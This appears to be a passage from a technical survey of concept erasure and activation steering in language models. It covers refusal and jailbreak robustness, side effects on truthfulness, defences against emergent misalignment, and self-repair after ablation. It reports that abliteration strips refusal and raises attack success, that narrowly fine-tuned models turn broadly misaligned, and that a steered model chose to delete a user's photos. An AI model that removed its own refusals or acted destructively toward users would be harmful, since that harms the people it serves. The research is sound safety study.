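If a benign feature is correlated with harmfulness, no edit can keep that feature fully readable and also make the activations independent of harmfulness. Suppose that requests about poisons are harmful more often than other requests. A model that can tell whether a request is about poisons then has some information about whether it is harmful. This limit comes from the correlation and applies in linear settings too. How much a developer must give up depends on how much of the information the model needs is correlated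 with harmfulness.

Work on nonlinear erasure usually assumes that a concept can be separated from the rest of the activation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) assumes that part of the activation is independent of the concept, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) models each activation as a function of the concept and a complementary factor to preserve. Even with such assumptions, erasing the concept is hard. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues blocked particular nonlinear predictors, but different ones could still recover the concept. Stronger methods also tend to disturb more of the network. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that two nonlinear erasers, KRaM and Obliviator, generally left activations much less similar to the originals than the linear erasers INLP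 and LEACE did.

In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) try to limit this disturbance. Their method changes the activations in small steps that make the concept harder to classify, keeping each step within the region where activations from natural inputs lie. Across 119 settings, including 13 language models, its best version achieved state-of-the-art nonlinear erasure. Such results suggest that better methods can reduce the damage, though correlated concepts limit how much.

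### Concentrating the concept first

Yang and colleagues propose retraining the model so that a linear edit is enough. Their method, concept concentration (COCA), rewrites the training answers so that the model learns to reason about a request, list the concepts in it, check whether any are unsafe, and only then refuse or reply. They trained on 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 ordinary ones, using new answers written by GPT-4o. They paired COCA with two ways of learning an edit. ReFT learns an edit to the activations within a small subspace, and LoFiT learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads.

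Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoFiT with ordinary training answers let through 2.5% of plain harmful requests but 44.9% of jailbreaks. With COCA's answers, the jailbreak figure fell to 10.4%, and the average score on five maths and coding tests rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%. ReFT's jailbreak figure fell less, from 44.3% to 22.4%. Affine concept editing, which needs no training, let through 9.3% of jailbreaks but cut the test average to 7.3%. Representation rerouting let through 7.8% and still averaged 44.1% on the tests, although Yang and colleagues report that it can produce repetitive or nonsensical replies to jailbreaks.

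The safety gains are large, but they are weak evidence for the explanation. ReFT and LoFiT learn whatever edit best reproduces the training answers, without being required to erase harmfulness, so their failures on jailbreaks may simply reflect poor generalisation. The explicit reasoning could also account for much of COCA's benefit without any change in geometry. LoFiT trained on a different set of safety-reasoning answers, called SRG, reached 17.1%, about four fifths of the improvement. The gap between SRG and COCA was smaller still on Qwen-2.5-7B, where SRG reached 18.6% and COCA 16.9%, down from 40.0%. The content of the reasoning does matter, since replacing the specific concepts with a generic phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines" made every type of jailbreak more successful.

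As direct evidence of concentration, Yang and colleagues plot layer-16 activations, where harmful and harmless prompts separate more clearly after COCA. They also derive a formula in which the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label lies along the direction that a built-in concept classifier uses. The covariance with any yes-or-no label lies along a single direction, the difference of means, so the formula adds only that this direction matches the classifier's. To reach that match, the derivation assumes that the activations vary about equally in every direction, a condition under which a probe and a difference of means agree anyway. It also approximates the classifier's curved output with a straight line, and it does not show that nonlinear traces of harmfulness disappear.

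## Measured side effects on refusal, truthfulness and learning

Silencing a direction should disturb related features most, but developers can't work out from geometry alone which features of a large language model those are, so they have to test for side effects. A common test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 16,000 questions on 57 subjects. An edit that damages a model broadly will usually lower its MMLU score, but the score may barely change if the edit affects what the model refuses to do or how truthfully it answers.

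Preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, can reduce how well a model learns the task it is being trained on without lowering its MMLU score. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate (present invented information as fact) more often. Adding a hallucination vector during fine-tuning brought hallucination back to its original level and left MMLU intact, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning also reversed the increase in hallucination, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% and MMLU dropped substantially. Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two, though its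 accuracy on the new facts was still 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Refusal

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also leaves a model's safety unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then ran the models on three safety benchmarks. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a trained classifier judged what share of them the model carried out (the attack success rate). StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies against a rubric. XSTest mainly tests whether models refuse too much, but it also includes unsafe prompts, and they counted how often the models complied with those.

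| Model | HarmBench attack success, hallucination steering (strength 0 → 3) | Hallucination at strength 3 | HarmBench attack success, sycophancy steering (strength 0 → 3) | Sycophancy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

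Steering against hallucination made all three models much less likely to carry out harmful requests, yet they still hallucinated most of the time. Most of the safety improvement came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than it affects hallucination. That is hard to establish because the two scores are on different scales, and a score can stay near its ceiling even when the underlying tendency has weakened. Either way, a developer who stopped at a strength of 1.25 and checked only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have seen almost no effect and missed a large change in how the model responds to harmful requests.

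The fine-tuning data explains part of this. Without steering, attack success on Llama was 61% after training on the hallucination data and 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The gap was similar on the smaller Qwen model (72% against 20%) and the larger one (91% against 48%). Training on hallucinated answers seems to weaken refusal by itself, and much of the vector's effect may have come from preventing this. Plausibly, the hallucination data also teaches a model to answer whatever it is asked, and the vector happened to block this too. Tang and colleagues report no safety scores for the original models, so it isn't clear whether the steered models refused as often as they had before fine-tuning, less often or more often.

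The improvement was also uneven. On the two Qwen models, HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25–30% on the 7B model and 37–43% on the 14B model. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again.

Sycophancy steering gave smaller and less consistent changes. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose by 3.7 points, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the 7B Qwen model, the StrongREJECT score fell from 17% to 5%, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. On the 14B model, HarmBench attack success ended at its starting value, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Depending on which of these benchmarks they ran, a developer could have concluded that steering made the 14B model safer, less safe or no different.

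Each of these figures comes from a single training run, without confidence intervals, so changes of a few points may be noise. The large drops under hallucination steering are more convincing because they appear on all three models. The 14B results are less certain because Tang and colleagues chose which layers to steer by scaling up the 7B choices, without searching for the best ones.

Tang and colleagues report that MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep (one trait on one model across all strengths), but the range they give for Llama, 58.0% to 62.9%, is 4.9 points wide. Both can be true if that range pools the hallucination and sycophancy sweeps, though they don't say that it does. In that case, every score in one sweep is at least 0.7 points below every score in the other, and the gap comes from the fine-tuning data. If the range describes a single sweep, steering may have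 lowered Llama's score by up to 4.9 points, and the claim that capability stayed flat is weaker for that model.

Unlearning can change refusal rates much more. Dang and colleagues used representation misdirection, with targets built from concept vectors, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from models. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gives a score of about 25%, to measure how much of this knowledge the models lost. They counted refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I apologize".

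When the target added a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from refusing 3.8% of harmless instructions to refusing all of them. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 62.5, about the same as with a random vector (62.7). A multiple-choice exam can miss that a model has become useless as an assistant, because scoring usually compares the probabilities of the answer letters and doesn't require a written reply. When the target instead ablated the refusal vector, refusal of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, and MMLU dropped more, to 55.1.

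### Truthfulness

The same method can make a model less truthful. Dang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In its MC2 version, several of the answers listed for a question can be true. The researchers took a truth vector from a probe trained on true and untrue answers, and used it for unlearning on Zephyr-7B, a small chat model.

| Unlearning target | WMDP (lower = more unlearned) | MMLU | TruthfulQA MC2 |
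|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Ablate the truth vector | 32.9 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Ablate a random vector | 50.2 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| Add the truth vector | 28.2 | 54.9 | 62.3 |
| Add a random vector | 25.6 | 55.9 | 55.9 |

Ablating the truth vector lowered truthfulness by 15 points, while ablating a random vector did not lower it. The random ablation is weak evidence about whether unlearning in general damages truthfulness, because it hardly changed the model and removed very little hazardous knowledge. Adding a random vector is a better control, since it removed even more of the knowledge than ablating the truth vector did and left the MC2 score about where it was. The loss of truthfulness therefore seems to depend on the truth vector and not on unlearning as such. On Mistral-7B, truthfulness fell less, from 42.6 to 37.4.

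The word "ablation" is misleading here. In the formula, a coefficient of c = 1 removes only the activation's projection onto the vector, but Dang and colleagues used c = 50 for the truth vector on Zephyr and c = 60 on Mistral. If an activation has a projection of 2, c = 50 gives a target of 2 − 100 = −98, which is far in the opposite direction. Training may never reach such a target, but it pushes that way, so the models may have become less truthful because training reversed the truth signal rather than removing it. The same may be true of the refusal ablation on Llama, which used c = 60. These experiments show that side effects can depend on which concept is chosen, but they are poor evidence of what removing only the projection (c = 1) would do.

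The change also extended to the models' answers to questions about everyday misconceptions, although the forget set consisted of biology papers and computer code and the retain set of Wikipedia text. Other side effects depended on the layer where training intervened. Ablating a random vector was nearly harmless at layer 7, which produced the results above, but at layer 30 it lowered MC2 to 45.7 and MMLU to 30.9, so the random control no longer isolated the effect of a concept. When the truth vector was found with a difference of means instead of the probe, ablation reduced truthfulness less (MC2 fell to 47.2) but general knowledge more (MMLU fell to 47.1).

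A side effect can improve a model's score on a benchmark for the targeted concept. Dang and colleagues ablated a stereotype vector and tested the models on sentences with a missing word, where the options were a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated word that made no sense in the sentence. Mistral chose the stereotype in 42.5% of cases, down from 60.8%, mostly because it chose unrelated words more often. Their share rose from 7.8% to 21.0%, which accounts for 13.2 of the 18.3 points, so the drop overstates the reduction in bias.

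The same study found that ablation can severely impair learning from examples in a prompt. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.8% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark when the prompt included five worked examples. After the researchers ablated a vector for the presence of such examples, it solved 1.4%. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 71.8 to 57.1, so MMLU alone would have understated the damage. The random control is again not directly comparable, because the researchers tested it on prompts without examples, where the original model solved only 10.1%.

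Edits to finished models suggest that targeting refusal can also affect truthfulness. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used *abliteration*, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, to stop a model from refusing legitimate legal texts. Scores on MMLU and two other capability tests changed by at most one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. The HarmBench attack success rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, and was 82.5% for a publicly available model made with a different edit of the same base model. The edited model also wrote better summaries, keeping crucial details of an offence that the original sometimes left out.

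*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared 21,600 decisions by edited and unedited models from two families. Removing refusal shifted the models' optimism in the same direction in both families and reduced their use of words that express uncertainty, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions between the families. Worse instruction-following did not explain the shifts. The study also withdrew an earlier finding that the edit had removed the models' doubt, because the pilot had compared two models compressed by different methods and the compression had produced the difference. An audit of side effects therefore needs a control that differs from the edited model only in the edit.

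### Learning from the fine-tuning data

A developer who steers during fine-tuning still wants the model to learn something from the data. This matters most when what the model learns also affects its behaviour in other areas, as in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area tends to behave badly in unrelated ones. For example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

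Kaczér and colleagues compared ways of preventing emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 32B version. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. To measure emergent misalignment, they asked 24 open-ended questions on other topics and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They measured the narrow behaviour the same way, using 30 held-out questions from the training domain. One defence added an "evil" vector during fine-tuning, at a strength of 5. Another mixed in 5% of selected safety data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the 7B model.

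| Training data | Other topics: no defence | Other topics: evil vector | Other topics: selected data | Same topic: no defence | Same topic: evil vector | Same topic: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 51.28 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 3.93 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 29.67 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 1.75 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.17 | 18.23 |

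The evil vector cut emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, and the models gave fewer incoherent answers. But on three of the four datasets it kept the model from fully learning what the data taught, and the 32B model lost even more of that learning. The 32B model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 64.33% to 3.20% on medical questions and from 31.33% to 0.87% on legal questions.

Kaczér and colleagues use the narrow task as a test of precision, since a defence that blocked only the spread of misalignment would still let the model learn the taught behaviour. The vector failed this test on bad legal advice, which the model did not learn, though that is little loss in itself. Harmful legal advice may be partly an expression of the evil trait, so the vector would supply some of what the model would otherwise have had to learn. Insecure code may depend less on that trait, which would explain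 why the model still learned it.

The strength of steering affects the trade-off between reducing emergent misalignment and keeping the narrow behaviour. On the medical data, a strength of 1.5 lowered emergent misalignment to 1.46% and kept the narrow behaviour at 49.53%, almost its full level. On the legal data, no strength achieved both. On the code data, a weak vector (strength 1) raised the share of incoherent answers to general questions from 19% to 55%. Because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, the low misalignment score for that run (0.72%) is partly an artefact. Each of these scores comes from one run, and the incoherence did not fall steadily as the strength rose.

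Fine-tuning with the vector worked well on harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues built a set of algebra problems in which the symbols for operations such as addition and multiplication swap meanings, so the model has to override the meanings it learned earlier. Accuracy with the vector was within about 5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at all four levels of difficulty, and higher at two of them. A different method, which penalized the model for departing from its original output probabilities, prevented it from learning the swapped meanings at all. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data, the vector raised average accuracy over five runs from 40.7% to 48.9%. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why, but suggest the vector may have reduced overfitting.

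### When the model learns from its own answers

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Here the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Kaczér and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Without the vector, accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66%. With the evil vector, it ended at 66.00% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38.33% at a strength of 5. These are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points when the vector was used and 3 when it wasn't.

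The likely reason is that the vector interferes with the answers the model is supposed to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning the data supplies the correct answers, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that the model writes itself. The training figures are consistent with this, since the model got none of the training problems right with the vector switched on at a strength of 1. Kaczér and colleagues tested the version of each model that had earned the highest reward during training. If reward collapsed soon after training began, the final score of 66.00% probably comes from an early version, close to the untrained model.

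The experiment is small, and the test is described as having 1,319 problems in one place and 100 in another. Allowing for rounding, the reported averages are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is what three runs on 100 problems would produce. A drop from 91% to 38% is still far too large to blame on the size of the test. It also happened on a harmless task whose data contained no evil trait to guard against.

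### Alternatives with fewer measured costs

The selected safety data avoided most of these problems. Kaczér and colleagues started from a large collection of harmless conversations and scored each answer by how much less probable it was to deliberately misaligned models than to an aligned one:

score = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

L_mis is the misaligned models' average loss on the answer, L_al is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small number that keeps very low values of L_al from dominating the score. An answer with L_mis = 3 and L_al = 1 scores about 2, while one with L_mis = 1.1 and L_al = 1 scores about 0.1 and shows little about how the models differ. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals. The researchers filtered these out because they made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

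With 5% of such data, emergent misalignment on the 7B model fell by 94.3% on average, and the narrow behaviour stayed at or near its full level. However, between 11% and 15% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 2% to 6% with the evil vector. On the 32B model, 7.89% of general answers were still misaligned after training on the medical data with a 5% share, compared with 0.38% with the vector. Raising the share to 50% reduced this to 0.42%. In the reinforcement learning experiment, mixing in unselected safety data did not harm accuracy, which was between 91% and 94% at shares of 5% and 20%.

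*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) intervenes more selectively inside the network and comes closest to reporting no side effects. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features drawn from tens of thousands. Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 features that made a normal model misaligned when strengthened and repaired a misaligned model when weakened. During fine-tuning, they penalised any movement of these features in the misaligned direction beyond their level in the original model. If a harmful feature has a level of 1 in the original model and rises to 3, the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4, but if it falls to 0.5, the penalty is zero. Unlike a constant vector, the penalty has no effect until training starts to strengthen a harmful feature.

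On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, this penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% of its original level. A variant with a different choice of features cut misalignment by about 98%, with 1.43 points more incoherence and better performance on the narrow task. The claim of no loss in task performance is based on this variant. Side effects were larger in some settings. With the financial data, the strongest penalty lowered misalignment from 40% to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers above the penalised one nearly eliminated this incoherence.

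Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran preventative steering on the same tasks and found that their penalty prevented more misalignment for the same performance on the narrow task. They mainly measured misalignment, incoherence, refusals and narrow-task performance. These measures cover more than a capability score would, but the researchers could still have missed a shift in truthfulness like the one Dang and colleagues found.

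### What capability tests would have missed

MMLU scores alone would have given Tang and colleagues almost no sign of the large fall in attack success under hallucination steering or the rise in unsafe compliance on the 14B model under sycophancy steering. MMLU often fell in Dang and colleagues' experiments, but the scores couldn't show what else had changed. Zephyr's MMLU scores differed by only 2.9 points between adding and ablating the truth vector, while its truthfulness scores differed by 22.3 points.

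The failure that Kaczér and colleagues found in reinforcement learning is different, because an ordinary maths test exposed it. Testing only models trained with supervised fine-tuning would have missed it, because the same vector did no harm there. A developer who changes the kind of training therefore has to test the silencing method's effect on capabilities again.

Adding more benchmarks helps only if someone thinks of the right ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) proposes checking for side effects of steering more systematically, by steering each behaviour on a list in turn and measuring all the others as the strength increases. For each prompt, a straight line fitted to the scores gives the change in one behaviour per unit of steering on another. The slopes go into a table of cross-effects, which would show a link between hallucination and refusal even if nobody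 had suspected one. The method first finds how far each behaviour can be steered before the text degenerates, so that broken output isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour. It also pools prompts from many contexts, because a side effect can appear only where the affected behaviour could occur.

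## Backup components that take over without retraining

An ablation can also have less effect than expected, because later components may make up for the missing one within the same forward pass, without any change to the weights. Researchers call this self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup" attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that became more active when the researchers ablated other heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

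A language model gives every next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the residual stream is a sum, each layer's output adds a definite amount to the logit of the model's top answer, and this amount is the layer's direct effect. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and repeated it with 15 alternative prompts.

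For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, which they called erasure. These layers lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated.

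In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 1.0 lowered the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. This was the most regular compensation in the study, and almost all of it came from later layers erasing less rather than from backups contributing more. On average, repair was incomplete in every layer past the thirteenth.

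McGrath and colleagues give a toy model that distinguishes erasure from self-repair. Let the output be x + f, where x is an early component that copies the input and f is a later component. With erasure, f is always −x, so for an input of 5 the output is 5 − 5 = 0 before x is ablated and 0 + 0 = 0 after. With self-repair, f is zero unless x is missing, in which case f copies the input, so the output is 5 both times. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either network, because f already cancelled x in the first and takes over from it in the second.

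Backups can form without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout had been one explanation for backups, but DeepMind trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break a component and so favour networks that tolerate the loss, but they call this conjecture.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

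Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families, on the kind of text used for pretraining. This is a less drastic edit than removing a whole layer and a broader test than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

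Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. They had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but did not get them. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

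The network's final normalisation can offset part of the effect of removing a head. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, which scales up the rest by about 1.02. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component behaves differently. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tested tokens under resample ablation and on all of them when the head's output was set to zero.

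Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

The other mechanism is "anti-erasure" by individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators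 on more than 16% of tokens, so a developer could not prevent the compensation by also silencing a short, fixed list of neurons.

Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative reason why backups exist. The residual stream may act as a draft of the answer, with each layer correcting the errors that remain. If ablation stops a head from doing its usual job, a later head that can do the same job would then do it. In support, they report that the backup heads of GPT-2 Small do the same work as the main heads on some ordinary text, and start doing it when they receive the input the main heads normally get. However, some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, which counts against this explanation.

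### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that some later components always oppose the ablated one and ablation only releases this opposition. Removing a component entirely can't test this idea because it only allows a comparison of before and after, so they changed the component's signal in increments.

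Researchers gave four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the answer. Setting these neurons to their activations on the opposite statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer but left the rest intact.

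The dose λ sets how much of its normal signal the core carries. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 1, and a dose of λ sets the activation on the true statement to 1 + 3λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value of 4. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which of the two statements is in the input. At λ = −1 its value is −2, which is the signal for the wrong answer.

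In an ordinary ablation, nobody chooses the value of λ. Replacing this neuron's activation with zero is equivalent to setting λ = −⅓. For a pair with activations of 1.5 and 0.5, it is equivalent to λ = −2, well past a full swap. A developer who zeroes a neuron across a dataset therefore applies a different intervention to each prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later direction contributes at each dose. They held the core at that dose, swapped the later direction's activation for its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. A positive contribution E means that the direction supports the correct answer, and a negative one that it opposes it. Their proposed law is

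E = own + γλ

where own is the contribution when the core carries no signal and γ is how strongly the direction depends on the core. They call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. The table gives two invented examples, both with own = 1.

| Dose λ | Signal in the core | Counterweight (γ = −3) | Relay (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −2 | +4 |
| 0 | None | +1 | +1 |
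| −1 | Reversed | +4 | −2 |

The counterweight's value changes with the first small reduction in the core's signal, and in the same proportion throughout. A backup that switches on would stay at −2 until the signal fell below some threshold. Someone who saw only the counterweight's values at λ = 1 and λ = 0 would miss this difference and might conclude that a backup had switched on. If the core contributes 6 at λ = 1 and nothing at λ = 0, and the contributions are additive, the total falls from 6 − 2 = 4 to 0 + 1 = 1. The ablation then lowers the total by 3, half of what the core contributed.

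How much individual neurons compensated varied across models. When the core was fully reversed in Gemma, the contribution of a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" to the correct answer, summed over true and false statements, rose from −2.1 to +1.1. This neuron alone restored 17% of the lead lost on true statements and 25% on false ones. The featured neuron in Qwen rose from −5.7 to −1.0, so it compensated only by opposing the correct answer less. In Llama, the featured neuron made almost no difference to the outcome.

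### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the cores, choosing ones whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". They report that 68 follow the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They counted a direction as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, however well a straight line fitted its values. The count therefore shows that most of these directions depend on the core, but not that the relationship is linear.

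That evidence is fairly good within limits. The researchers fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but only with separate values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements, which assumes no law, predicted the new points better than the lines did, so the response is smooth and roughly straight but measurably curved. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off and the law no longer applies.

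The weights also support the claim that the opposition was there all along. The more closely a direction's input weights matched what the core writes, the larger its γ tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The pretrained versions of the models showed the same compensation, so chat training did not create it. The law also held for seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 Small, where the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. All seven were counterweights, and five were among the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The head with the steepest slope was already known to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict.

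This account fits much of the earlier evidence. Anti-erasure neurons and the late MLP layers in the Hydra study are both counterweights. The account also fits backups whose contribution grows. With own = 3 and γ = −1, a component contributes 2 normally and 3 once the core's signal is gone. Uneven doses could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although nobody has tested this on their data. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the output of one GPT-2 head with its average, 40% of the prompt pairs received a dose outside the range where the law holds.

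The two accounts conflict over normalisation. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to it, whereas Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. Their different methods could explain the gap. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's contribution, which tends to shorten the residual stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposite one, which doesn't necessarily shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their figure does not apply to deletions. Since most silencing methods delete something, normalisation remains a second cause of self-repair, and the claim of a single explanation is too strong.

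The main experiment also covers only one prompt template, a one-word answer and statement pairs that the model already judged correctly. A behaviour such as flattery spans many sentences, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law extends to generated text.

### The pain directions

If removing a component changes nothing, it may also be because the model never used it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction for pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference in means between sentences about painful situations and controls such as fear and anger, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls. They ablated the pain direction by projecting it out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, then gave the models 100 conversations in which a user manipulated, insulted or repeatedly rejected them.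 In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially the same as before.

Gemma 2 2B Instruct was the exception. After the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction, it treated the hostile messages as jokes in 26 of 100 replies. It never did this when unedited, or after they removed a fear, negative-emotion or random direction.

Redundancy could explain the other 24 results, but a backup would have had to use a different direction, because the edit prevented later layers from writing the missing signal back along the same one. Tagliabue and colleagues also removed a larger subspace built from the pain directions of several layers, and again saw no change. That makes a nearby copy less likely, though the information could still have been elsewhere.

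The models may not have used the direction to write these replies. Adding it to the activations does change behaviour, sometimes drastically. In 75% of trials with the pain vector, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photos rather than press a button that did nothing. It did so in 13% of trials with a random vector and in none without steering. This shows that later layers can respond to the direction when it is strong, but not that they rely on it at its usual strength. Without steering, the same model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials that followed hostile conversations, even though such conversations raise the activation along the pain direction.

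The test may also have had nothing to detect. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the unedited models showed no distress for the ablation to remove. The models mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings. Some of the other ablation methods also removed the direction only partly, and one lowered the projection by only about 40%. Abliteration, the same kind of edit aimed at refusal, does change behaviour, so the method can work when a model clearly shows the behaviour and relies on the direction. The pain result fits three explanations about equally well: other components carry the same information, the model doesn't use the direction, or the test is insensitive.

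### Choosing what to silence

Self-repair can cause ablation to rank components in the wrong order of importance. Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the logit of an unwanted answer, but later layers restore 70% of that when A is ablated, while component B adds 1.0 and has no backup. Ablating A lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating B lowers it by 1.0, so a developer who ranks them by ablation would silence B and leave the larger contributor in place. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may be common, because more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

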